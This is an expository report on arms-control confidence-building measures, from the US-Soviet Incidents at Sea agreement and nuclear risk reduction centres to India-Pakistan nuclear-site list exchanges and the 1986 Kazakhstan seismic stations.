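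Negotiations over fixed minimum distances could easily have run past the summit deadline. A distance that is safe between two destroyers is not safe between a carrier and a trawler, so the negotiators would have needed a table of distances and a way to measure them at sea in 1972. A fixed minimum also encourages captains to come that close. A large enough minimum would have kept American surveillance away from the Soviet fleet, which may have been part of its appeal to Moscow.

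The general wording had a drawback, since two navies can disagree in good faith about what "prudence" requires of a pilot. Russian officials were still asking for specific distances in 2016 and 2017. Moss, although he writes from within the American naval establishment, thinks they may now have a point, because radar, satellite positioning and cameras make a distance easy to measure and a breach easy to prove. Navies can negotiate such figures. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that Britain and Russia revised the safe distances in their own agreement in 2021 to allow for modern weapons. But they did so 35 years after the original agreement and without a summit deadline.

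The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. A submarine is useful because the other navy does not know where it is, and hardly any rule for avoiding underwater collisions would work unless somebody disclosed a position. Leaving these encounters out avoided the trade-off between transparency and security and made the deal easier to reach, but it left one dangerous kind of encounter without rules.

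Finally, the rules applied only on and over the high seas, not in territorial waters, where the two governments disagreed about what warships could do. This gap mattered little for sixteen years.

### The yearly review

The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973, as Winkler recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation not to posture, not to look for secrets, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might sometimes be right. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev angrily asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast and from then on told people that Weinel was an honest man. A year later in Moscow, Weinel's bags arrived about four minutes after he did, while his Soviet hosts checked their watches.

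The meeting also produced a protocol, dated 22 May 1973, in which the two governments promised not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships. This protected the merchant fleet that Moscow had worried about. The protocol did not extend the whole agreement to merchant ships, though writers often describe it that way.

The format has stayed much the same. Senior officers review the past year's encounters at sea and in the air and look for ways to avoid repeating them. They don't try to settle political disputes.

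The arrangement came under pressure in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American landing ship *Harlan County* was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy complained of six violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by 26 April. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* describes the argument in Washington over whether to postpone that year's review, due in Moscow on 12 May. The head of the US Navy considered postponing it, but M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser at the Pentagon, objected that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation. He added that the United States was supposed to seek redress for violations at the review, so the violations were a reason to attend.

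Cifrino won the argument, and the delegation went. It declined the more lavish hospitality, and its Soviet hosts, somewhat annoyed, kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews of 1981 to 1983 were just as austere. In 1981 the Soviet visitors' sightseeing was limited to the Smithsonian museums and a home-and-garden store in Virginia.

These meetings seem to have changed how crews behaved. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary and a critic of the Soviet Union, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed their own procedures after Soviet officers complained about how American fighters closed in on Soviet bombers. Officials rarely volunteer that their own side had to adjust, which makes his account more believable.

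### Did incidents become rarer?

Nearly every writer on the agreement thinks incidents at sea declined after it. Winkler writes that they "dropped off substantially" in the first decade, and McKinney accepts that Winkler has shown a dramatic fall in both their number and severity. In 1985 Lehman said their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

None of them gives yearly counts to support this. The closest thing to a data set is the list of some 250 hostile encounters in Winkler's book, according to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*. A list compiled mainly from American material shows what kinds of encounters happened but is a poor guide to how often they happened.

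Other changes may also have reduced incidents. Winkler attributes the incidents of the 1960s partly to the Vietnam War, which brought large American fleets close to Soviet ships, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Détente may have calmed both navies regardless of any rules. During the lull of 1968 and 1969, incidents fell sharply without an agreement, then rose again within a year. The agreement may also have led captains to report more near misses, because their navies now had an attaché to complain to and a yearly meeting to prepare for. That would raise the recorded number and hide some of the improvement.

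It is still most plausible that incidents really declined, mainly because the reported decline lasted. American officials went on describing fewer and milder incidents even though relations between the two governments were bad again by 1980 and the Soviet navy was larger than in 1970. The cases where one navy named a practice and the other dropped it are better evidence than general claims of a decline, although nearly all the accounts of them come from American witnesses.

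### The airliner and the Black Sea

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. The Soviet navy then harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage, which Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested as the agreement prescribed. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the U.S. Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviet ships complied. At the 1984 review Kurth found the Soviet officers open about what had happened and anxious to save the agreement.

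Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought that the Soviet navy valued the agreement politically, because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. If Melanson was right, the Soviet admirals had a reason apart from safety to restrain their captains. That would also help to explain why the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

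The 1988 collisions were harder to handle because they happened in Soviet territorial waters. Ships have a right of "innocent passage" through another state's territorial waters if they do nothing threatening, and the two governments disagreed about how far this right extended to warships. Since 1979 the United States had been sending ships into disputed waters to assert such rights. In early 1988 two American warships sailed close to the Crimean coast, and Soviet ships rammed both.

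INCSEA did not cover territorial waters, but the officers discussed the matter at that summer's review anyway. A Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and recommended that Washington back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments adopted a common interpretation of innocent passage. The Soviet Union accepted the right, and the United States tacitly stopped demonstrating it off Crimea. Diplomats wrote the interpretation, but the review had let the Soviets raise their complaint with an American admiral who could take it to Washington.

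### Close passes since 2014

Russia inherited the agreement from the Soviet Union, and by then other Western navies had copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven agreements besides the American one, starting with Britain in 1986, West Germany in 1988 and France, Italy and Norway in 1989. Turkey signed the last, with Russia, in 2004. This suggests that navies thought the rules were worth having, although Britain signed fourteen years after the United States did.

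Encounters became more frequent again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. Winkler, writing soon afterwards, called these passes and a barrel roll over an American reconnaissance plane "rare hiccups". In February 2017 Russian aircraft made low passes on the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea, and one came within 200 yards at more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter flew within fifty feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea, or within five by some reports.

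The review process was working normally in these years, and the two navies met in Moscow in June 2016 and at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* cites recent Russian intercepts and ship encounters as typical of the topics discussed at the second meeting. The *Porter* incident came after the first meeting and the patrol-plane incident after the second, so the sequence Lehman described, in which a complaint ended the practice, was not repeated.

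The most likely reason is that some of these passes were deliberate signals. INCSEA works best at stopping reckless behavior, which embarrasses admirals, and habits that neither side particularly needs. A government that sends a pilot low over a destroyer to show its displeasure already knows the rule and has decided that breaking it is worth a protest from the other side.

Publicity also makes it harder to handle incidents quietly. In June 2021 the British destroyer *HMS Defender* sailed close to Crimea with journalists on board, and Russian ships and aircraft confronted it. Anthony and colleagues note that the British-Russian agreement offered a confidential way to discuss the incident, but the journalists would have had to agree not to report what they had seen. The 1972 negotiators had no reason to plan for this, or for false tracking signals. Also in June 2021, such signals showed the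 *Defender* and a Dutch frigate heading for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port elsewhere.

The navies met again in Moscow in 2018 and in Washington in 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, the agreement's forty-ninth anniversary, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That was still the latest meeting when Anthony and colleagues wrote in March 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The war strained the agreement but did not end it, and in 2022 Winkler argued that the agreement was meant for exactly this kind of tension.

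In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore high-level military contact, which had been suspended since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). It is unclear whether the yearly naval reviews have also resumed. They have lapsed before, once for several years, and the navies later restarted them.

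### A success, or a change of form?

Winkler judges the agreement favourably. He argues that navies can coordinate despite political hostility, and partly because of it, since hostility makes accidents more dangerous. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones had reached a similar view in his 1985 article on the agreement, "A Quiet Success for Arms Control".

In *Beyond Competition?*, a talk at the Wilson Center, the Wuhan University historian Yuan Zhang drew on American government records of the negotiation to argue that each government cared most about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement did not ease the tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

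The record of the talks supports much of this. The United States kept its submarines out of the rules and remained free to follow Soviet ships closely. The Soviet navy gained protection for merchant ships and a status that its rivals at home lacked. Both sides kept spying on each other, and when the United States pressed a legal claim in 1988, it did so in waters the rules did not cover.

Winkler could accept nearly all of that. He doesn't say that the agreement made the two countries friendlier, and by replacing collisions with complaints it did change the form of the confrontation for the better. Zhang's objection is stronger against bolder claims, such as McKinney's remark that INCSEA "contributed considerably to the Cold War staying cold". For a quarter of a century before 1972, the two sides had shot down aircraft and rammed ships without going to war over it. That may mean that these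 incidents were less likely to escalate than people feared. It may also mean that the two governments had been lucky, and that their luck would have run out with larger fleets and more nuclear weapons at sea. Which explanation is right matters for the claim that INCSEA helped prevent war, but not for the claim that it made encounters safer.

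## How have rivals exchanged data and warnings while keeping their secrets?

The negotiators of INCSEA protected the secrecy of submarines by leaving them out of the 1972 rules. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union does cover them. Each country promises to tell the other at least a day before one of its submarines tests a long-range missile, but for the submarine's location it need only name a quarter of the ocean. Designing a notification or a regular data exchange mostly involves choices like this one. Negotiators have to settle what triggers a message, which facts it includes and in what form, who sends it, what the receiver may ask, and what to leave out.

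### Accidents and false alarms, 1971

The first agreement of this kind came out of SALT, the talks on limiting nuclear missiles that opened in November 1969. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, so they set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the groups had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971. The two governments signed both agreements on 30 September, and they took effect that day, eight months before the first limits on missiles were signed.

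The Accidents Measures Agreement requires each government to notify the other in four cases. If an event could create a risk of nuclear war, a government must give notice immediately when an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, when its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications. It must also announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its own territory in the other's direction.

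The governments send urgent messages by hotline and can choose the channel for the rest. Either government may ask for information about other unexplained nuclear incidents, but the other government has no duty to answer. The agreement contains no standard form for these messages.

Its first article commits each government to maintain its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", which requires little of them. In *Reimagining Risk Reduction*, Sokov, Shah and colleagues (2025) attribute such clauses to different negotiating habits. The Americans cared about specific notices and channels, while the Soviet side usually wanted to agree on principles first, so Washington accepted vague principles to get practical measures.

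The duty to report false alarms was tested on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided against escalating the alert. Nothing suggests that Moscow told Washington, and the story became public only in the 1990s. The wording of the duty gave Moscow an excuse for not reporting the alarm, since it was over before it created much risk. A government in that position also has a strong reason to keep quiet, because a report would reveal to its rival that its warning system is unreliable. Planned events are much easier to announce, and later agreements concentrated on them.

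### A watch room in each capital

In 1983 a group led by US senators John Warner, who had negotiated INCSEA, and Sam Nunn proposed that Washington and Moscow each set up a centre to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the senators also wanted the centres to stay in touch during incidents of nuclear terrorism and to discuss doctrine and forces.

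Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to let experts explore the idea of nuclear risk reduction centres. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* lists informal meetings on three days in 1986 and formal negotiations on three days in 1987. Six days of talks were therefore enough to reach an agreement, but it was signed on 15 September 1987, 22 months after the summit. The centres opened 199 days later, on 1 April 1988, whereas the hotline had opened 71 days after its agreement was signed.

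The centres had a narrower role than the senators had planned. According to CIA reports from the time, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the American delegation proposed wider uses, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. Some American commentators had suspected instead that the Reagan administration trimmed the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. The centres got no role in managing crises, which stayed with the hotline and the diplomats.

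The builders of the centres copied as much of the hotline as they could. The centres used the same type of equipment and maintenance procedures, with one American and one Soviet satellite circuit, and each side supplied encryption keys through its embassy. The United States provided the machines and the Soviet Union paid for its share. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, so notices to Russia go straight to the people most likely to misread a launch.

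Under the operating rules, both governments agree in advance on the content and format of each kind of message. They keep the messages confidential unless they agree otherwise, and representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year. When a new treaty requires new notices, the parties add them to the list of agreed messages. Either side may also send other messages as a sign of good will.

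According to the U.S. Department of State's *NRRC Watch Center*, staff work three eight-hour shifts with a qualified Russian speaker always on duty, and follow written procedures for every message in or out. In 2023 *Time* found messages arriving from Moscow every two hours, in a mixture of Russian and uneven English. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that the agreed formats in effect authorise routine notices in advance. Ministers don't have to approve each one, which probably speeds up the exchange more than the satellites do.

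### What a launch notice contains

Until 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had to announce only some of their missile tests. The 1971 agreement covered launches towards the other country. Under INCSEA, they warned ships and aircraft away from dangerous areas but did not have to say what the danger was. SALT II would have covered more launches, but it left out submarine missiles and never came into force.

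In 1982 Reagan proposed advance notice of every long-range missile launch. Negotiators wrote similar procedures into the draft of START, the planned treaty on cutting missiles, which was not signed until 1991. In May 1988 the United States suggested making the procedures a separate agreement. Moscow accepted, and the foreign ministers signed it on 31 May, during the Moscow summit. As with the hotline, negotiators settled a small measure within weeks once they separated it from a large package that had held it up for years. The procedures were already drafted, and the summit provided a deadline.

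The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* contains the full text, which is about a page long. (ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles, and SLBMs are submarine-launched ones.) Each notice goes through the risk reduction centres and contains three pieces of information.

| Field | What the sender must give | What the sender may keep back |
|---|---|---|
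| Date | The planned launch date, at least 24 hours ahead | The hour, and any delay within a four-day window or a cancellation |
| Launch area | For a launch from land, the area; for a submarine, a quarter of an ocean or a named sea or bay | The submarine's position |
| Impact area | Coordinates of the area's corners, or of a circle's centre with its radius | The exact aiming point, since the sender decides how large the area is |

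The sender of a notice doesn't have to name the missile type, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test. START I later added technical details such as the radio frequencies the missile would use to send back flight data, and whether the sender would encrypt that data. The receiver has no right to question a particular notice, though the governments may agree to consult on how the arrangement is working.

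When Russia plans to test a missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea, aimed at the range on Kamchatka, the centre in Moscow sends the American centre the date, the name of the sea and the coordinates of the impact area at least a day ahead. The American centre translates the notice and passes it to the agencies concerned. When satellites detect a launch from the Barents Sea, officers can compare it with the notice, and tracking soon shows whether the missile is heading for Kamchatka. A false notice could disguise an attack for a few minutes at most, and a notice for one missile would not account for a launch of fifty.

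The vague entries do little harm because the receiver already has sensors that can detect the launch, and mainly needs to know that it is a test. The submarine's exact position would tell the receiver almost nothing more, and would be very useful to an American submarine trying to follow it.

### Traffic and what it achieved

The centres carried 1,800 messages between the two countries in their first year. By 1997 the American centre was also exchanging messages with many other countries, and it handled 15,000 that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures for 2022 that add up to nearly 5,000 messages, sent and received under about eight agreements. The largest group, 2,073, came from New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia sent 891 of these and the United States 1,182, close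 to the numbers of earlier years despite the invasion of Ukraine.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the volume of exchanges does not show that the risk of war fell, so they rely on two episodes instead. Gottemoeller has a stake in the answer because she is a former American under secretary of state for arms control.

On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut its military link to Moscow. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, reported the new alert level to Moscow through the centre and added, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." No treaty required this message, but the 1987 protocol allowed such extra messages, and the centre could send it at once because its staff were at their desks. Relations were good, however, and President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone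 President Bush, so Moscow would probably have understood the alert anyway.

In the other episode, a failure in 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radars detected the launch, and by Gottemoeller and Zhukov's account President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". They think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is part of the defence ministry, but it is a guess because no such notice was sent. In 1999 and 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to go further and share warning data in joint centres.

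Since then the two countries have exchanged fewer notices. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, tying its return to an end to American support for Ukraine, and the United States stopped sending its own notices under the treaty that June. Officials told Time that Russian notices would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 number. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Launch notices are covered by the separate 1988 agreement, which has no end date, and in February 2025 Sokov and colleagues wrote that Russia was still using its existing risk reduction arrangements. Separating launch notices from START in 1988 allowed the agreement to be signed sooner and the notices to continue when the larger treaties collapsed.

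The centres have even carried a notice about an attack. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile's range is too short for the 1988 agreement, and the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia had no duty to announce the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. But an automatic warning went to Washington thirty minutes beforehand. An American official confirmed the advance notice, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro through nuclear risk reduction channels* (2024). The warning did not help Dnipro, but it made American officers less likely to mistake a ballistic missile of unknown type for the start of something larger, which suited both governments.

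Moscow has been less willing to accept new duties. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry dismissed an American-led call for advance notice of missile launches and said that Russia did not consider the call addressed to it, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

### Questions about hacking, 2013 and 2016

In June 2013, after two years of talks on computer security, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to three links, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. Either government could now also use the risk reduction centres to make formal inquiries about a serious cyber incident. A voice line, built into the existing hotline system, would connect the White House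 cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of the Russian Security Council.

The governments didn't have to build anything for this, because both centres already had staff on duty day and night and a secure circuit between them. But in a launch notice a government announces something it is about to do and doesn't mind admitting, while a cyber inquiry usually concerns something the other government has done in secret and intends to deny.

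The first known use came in 2016, after Russian intelligence had broken into the Democratic Party's computers and somebody had scanned American states' election systems. In August the CIA director, John Brennan, phoned the head of the Russian security service about the matter. Obama warned Putin in person in September, and American officials publicly accused Russia on 7 October. Washington did not send a message through the centres until 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, according to CyberScoop's *Washington believes they stopped Russian hackers with a press release*. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, saw the message as a way to answer Russia's frequent complaint that Washington was not using the official channels.

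The US Senate Intelligence Committee later counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The Americans sent a warning and then technical details. Moscow denied any connection and said it had suffered some of the same attacks.

It is hard to credit the channel with much. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity "seemed to have curtailed" after the public accusation, but by then Washington had delivered at least five warnings by different routes. James Lewis, a security expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought the Russians had mostly finished what they set out to do. The channel was built to clear up misunderstandings, and in October 2016 neither government misunderstood the other. It might work better in the case its designers had in mind, where a power station fails and one government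 wrongly suspects the other, or after a serious AI accident.

### India and Pakistan's New Year lists

India and Pakistan have built a similar set of measures with far fewer sensors and a much shorter warning time. In the early 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1985 their leaders, Rajiv Gandhi and Zia-ul-Haq, agreed verbally not to attack each other's nuclear sites. The two governments signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force on 27 January 1991. They have exchanged lists of sites since 1 January 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

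The first list came six years after the verbal promise, so this was not a quick measure, but it has been unusually durable. Each New Year's Day, the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries give their lists to the other country's diplomats at the same time in New Delhi and Islamabad, so neither government has to go first. The lists give the locations of reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and other places that hold significant amounts of nuclear material. The governments don't publish the lists, and neither may inspect the other's sites to check them.

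In 1991 India and Pakistan agreed to announce large military exercises in advance and to keep combat aircraft away from the border. In 2005 they signed an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, which they had already been doing informally for several years. Each government must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day test window, through the foreign ministries and in a set format. It must not launch from within 40 kilometres of the border or the line dividing Kashmir, or aim at a point within 75 kilometres of either. A 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents closely resembles the American-Soviet one of 1971.

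The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan on giving notice of missile tests leaves out cruise missiles, which fly low like aircraft and which both countries now have in large numbers. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile about 120 kilometres into Pakistan, and did not publicly acknowledge the mistake until two days later. The agreement had no rule for such an accident, but the two armies had a telephone line that India could have used to report it.

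A hotline connects India's and Pakistan's directors general of military operations, the generals who run each army's current operations. It dates from around the 1971 war, and staff officers use it, usually once a week, to deal with firing and stray civilians along the Line of Control in Kashmir. In February 2021 the two directors used it to restore a ceasefire there that had largely broken down.

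### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, and on 7 May it struck targets inside Pakistan. The two countries then attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days, in their most serious fighting in decades.

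The directors' line did not prevent any of this. The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that his side tried to explain the first strikes to Pakistan soon afterwards, but that Pakistan turned the offer down and said a severe response was coming. On 10 May the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, telephoned Ghai at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea at 17:00. Shooting and drone flights continued for some hours that evening and then mostly ended. The two men spoke again on 12 May and agreed to keep the truce and to consider reducing troops near the border.

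The decision to stop fighting was probably made before the call at 15:35 on 10 May, at least on the Pakistani side. American officials had been telephoning both capitals, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him for his mediation, while India insists that the two officers settled the matter between themselves. The call set a time for the ceasefire, provided wording that covered all three services, and gave India a route it could accept because no third country was on the line. The two armies could then send the order to their units the same afternoon.

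India seems to have kept up the pressure until the end. General Anil Chauhan, who headed India's armed forces at the time, said in August 2026 that Sargodha, a major Pakistani air base, stayed on the list of approved targets even after Pakistan had asked to talk, because India wanted to make the final strike (The Week, *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?*, 2026). Generals often make such claims after a war, but his account is consistent with the view that the hotline conveyed the decision to stop and did little to bring it about.

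The promise about nuclear sites is harder to assess. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says in its 2026 yearbook that India hit air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles" and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Such bases probably fall outside the promise, which protects installations that hold nuclear material.

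Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha base, is an awkward case. *Why Kirana Hills Matters* (Khan, 2026) explains its long connection with Pakistan's nuclear programme. Chauhan said that India did not target the site, but that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of radars, may have come down there after failing to find one. An accidental hit would not break a promise against deliberate attack, so Chauhan had an incentive to call it an accident. Outsiders can't tell whether Pakistan had listed the site.

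The 2005 notice had little bearing on those four days, since it covers missile tests and these missiles were fired in combat. The two governments still exchanged lists of nuclear installations on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). Relations had been in deep freeze since the previous May, in the words of Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). They also kept exchanging prisoner lists, which a 2008 agreement requires every January and July. On 1 July 2026 Pakistan named 250 Indian prisoners and India named 439, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan, India exchange updated lists of prisoners under consular access agreement* (2026).

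India suspended the water treaty but kept exchanging the nuclear lists, most likely because withholding them would have put little pressure on Pakistan. A nuclear list mostly protects the government that hands it over, so stopping would have weakened the protection of India's own reactors. The New START notices gave Moscow more leverage, because American planners valued regular data about Russian missiles.

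### What an incomplete list is worth

One objection to the lists is that a government will leave out whatever it most wants to hide. After the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly believed that the other had omitted an enrichment plant, and no inspector can settle such a doubt. On this view, the lists protect power reactors that nobody planned to bomb, but not the secret plants that might tempt an attacker. They may also falsely reassure people who assume they are complete.

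Launch notices stand up to this objection fairly well. A government can declare a very large impact area or skip the notice altogether, but the other side's satellites will see the launch, and a pattern of unannounced launches would be plain within months. Most of the omissions are also written into the agreement, so the receiver knows what is missing. With the Indian and Pakistani lists, the receiver can find an omission only by spying, and can't complain without revealing what its spies know.

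Still, if a government leaves a plant off the list, it is harder for it to claim that an attacker broke the promise. That is some reason to declare a site once the rival has probably found it, because the government then reveals little and gains a claim to protection. Sites that are still secret will stay off the list, and the exchange was never likely to change that.

The lists are more useful to the officers who choose targets. An Indian planner who has the declared coordinates can mark them as places to avoid before a war begins, when there is time to check, instead of guessing which building near an air base holds radioactive material. In May 2025 both sides had lists that were four months old. The lists may have made no difference to what they hit, and Kirana Hills suggests one reason. A planner can avoid a declared site, but a drone that spends hours looking for radars may still come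 down on it unless someone has programmed the drone to stay clear.

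## What have rivals set up in days or weeks?

Rivals have occasionally set up confidence-building measures in days or weeks, whereas India and Pakistan needed six years to get from a verbal promise about nuclear sites to the first exchange of lists. In 1986 American seismologists were running instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site 48 days after a private group proposed it. In 1991 Gorbachev matched an American withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons within eight days, and in 2015 American and Russian officers agreed on flight-safety rules for Syria in under three weeks. A joint American-Russian centre took fifteen weeks from signature to start watching for false missile warnings at the turn of 2000. The two presidents agreed on a permanent version five months later, but it never opened.

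| Case | Opening step | Agreement | In use | What replaced long talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan | 22 May 1986, proposal in Moscow | 28 May 1986 | 9 July 1986 | Private scientists |
| Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons | 27 September 1991, Bush's speech | 5 October 1991, Gorbachev's reply | Withdrawals took more than a decade | Parallel announcements |
| Flight safety over Syria | 30 September 2015, first Russian air strikes | 20 October 2015 | 20 October 2015 | Immediate danger |
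| Year 2000 warning centre | February 1999, Russia accepts the idea | 13 September 1999 | 30 December 1999 | A fixed date |

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

In July 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and challenged the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called the offer propaganda and said nobody could verify it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the government, thought seismometers could solve the verification problem. An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, and instruments close to a test site can detect even very weak waves.

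Cochran first tried to go through the two governments. According to the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev in January 1986, asking each to let private scientists put stations around his country's test site. He showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington. The idea ended when Churkin insisted that the letters also ask the United States to join the moratorium, which was the main thing the two governments disagreed about.

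Scientists then found another way in. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, persuaded Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to hold a workshop in Moscow, where Cochran presented the plan on 22 May. On the last day Velikhov had an appointment with some Bulgarians, so he sent the Americans off to draft an agreement with his staff and signed it at seven that evening. The date was 28 May, according to Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, and *The New York Times* had the story the next day. (Cochran later told the Senate it was 25 May, which is probably a slip.)

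The agreement provided for jointly staffed stations around the main test site in each country, and it gave NRDC a month to start. NRDC employed no seismologists, so it recruited a team, mainly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. It raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence in a little over a week. The team reached Moscow at the beginning of July with twenty tons of equipment.

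Velikhov had signed before getting the approvals he needed, and while he was in hospital, officials told the Americans that they had no permission to travel to the test site. The objection was apparently that foreign instruments might record Soviet weapons tests. Cochran and a Soviet geophysicist, Vladimir Keilis-Borok, resolved it with a side memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests "is not necessary to the success of the joint research". The Americans were then allowed to go, and on 9 July they set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk.

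The Soviet leadership formally approved the project on the same day. The Communist Party Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) instructed the foreign ministry to inform Washington that the Soviet government supported the scientists' agreement. The resolution accepted a memo that senior ministers and officials had written on 25 June, so the government had been considering the matter for at least two weeks before the Americans set up their instruments. It also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations, so Moscow clearly saw the publicity as part of the benefit.

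By the end of August, three stations were running, each within about 200 kilometres of the test site. The teams got them running quickly by starting with portable, battery-powered recorders, most of which Scripps lent from stock. Meanwhile, the Soviet side drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, for high-frequency instruments that an American firm had to build specially. The teams were still installing those instruments in the spring of 1987.

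### What the stations could record

Under the side memorandum, the stations had to be off during each test once the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. A military official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments, and another came the day after. Getting the teams out to restart the equipment took so long that the stations were down about half the time that spring.

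Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the project was meant to show that a test ban could be verified, and under a ban the important explosions would be the unannounced ones. The shutdowns also had the benefit of making Moscow, which had never announced its tests before, tell an American environmental group about each one in advance. Still, the stations could show what an inspection system would be like, but they could not verify anything while the Soviet government could switch them off.

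The American government obstructed the other half of the deal. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites around the Nevada test site. The Reagan administration delayed their visas, then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring explosive power. The visitors refused and were limited to seven days in the country. They chose the Nevada sites from a room in La Jolla, California, using slides, rock samples and maps. A Soviet delegation got to Nevada only later.

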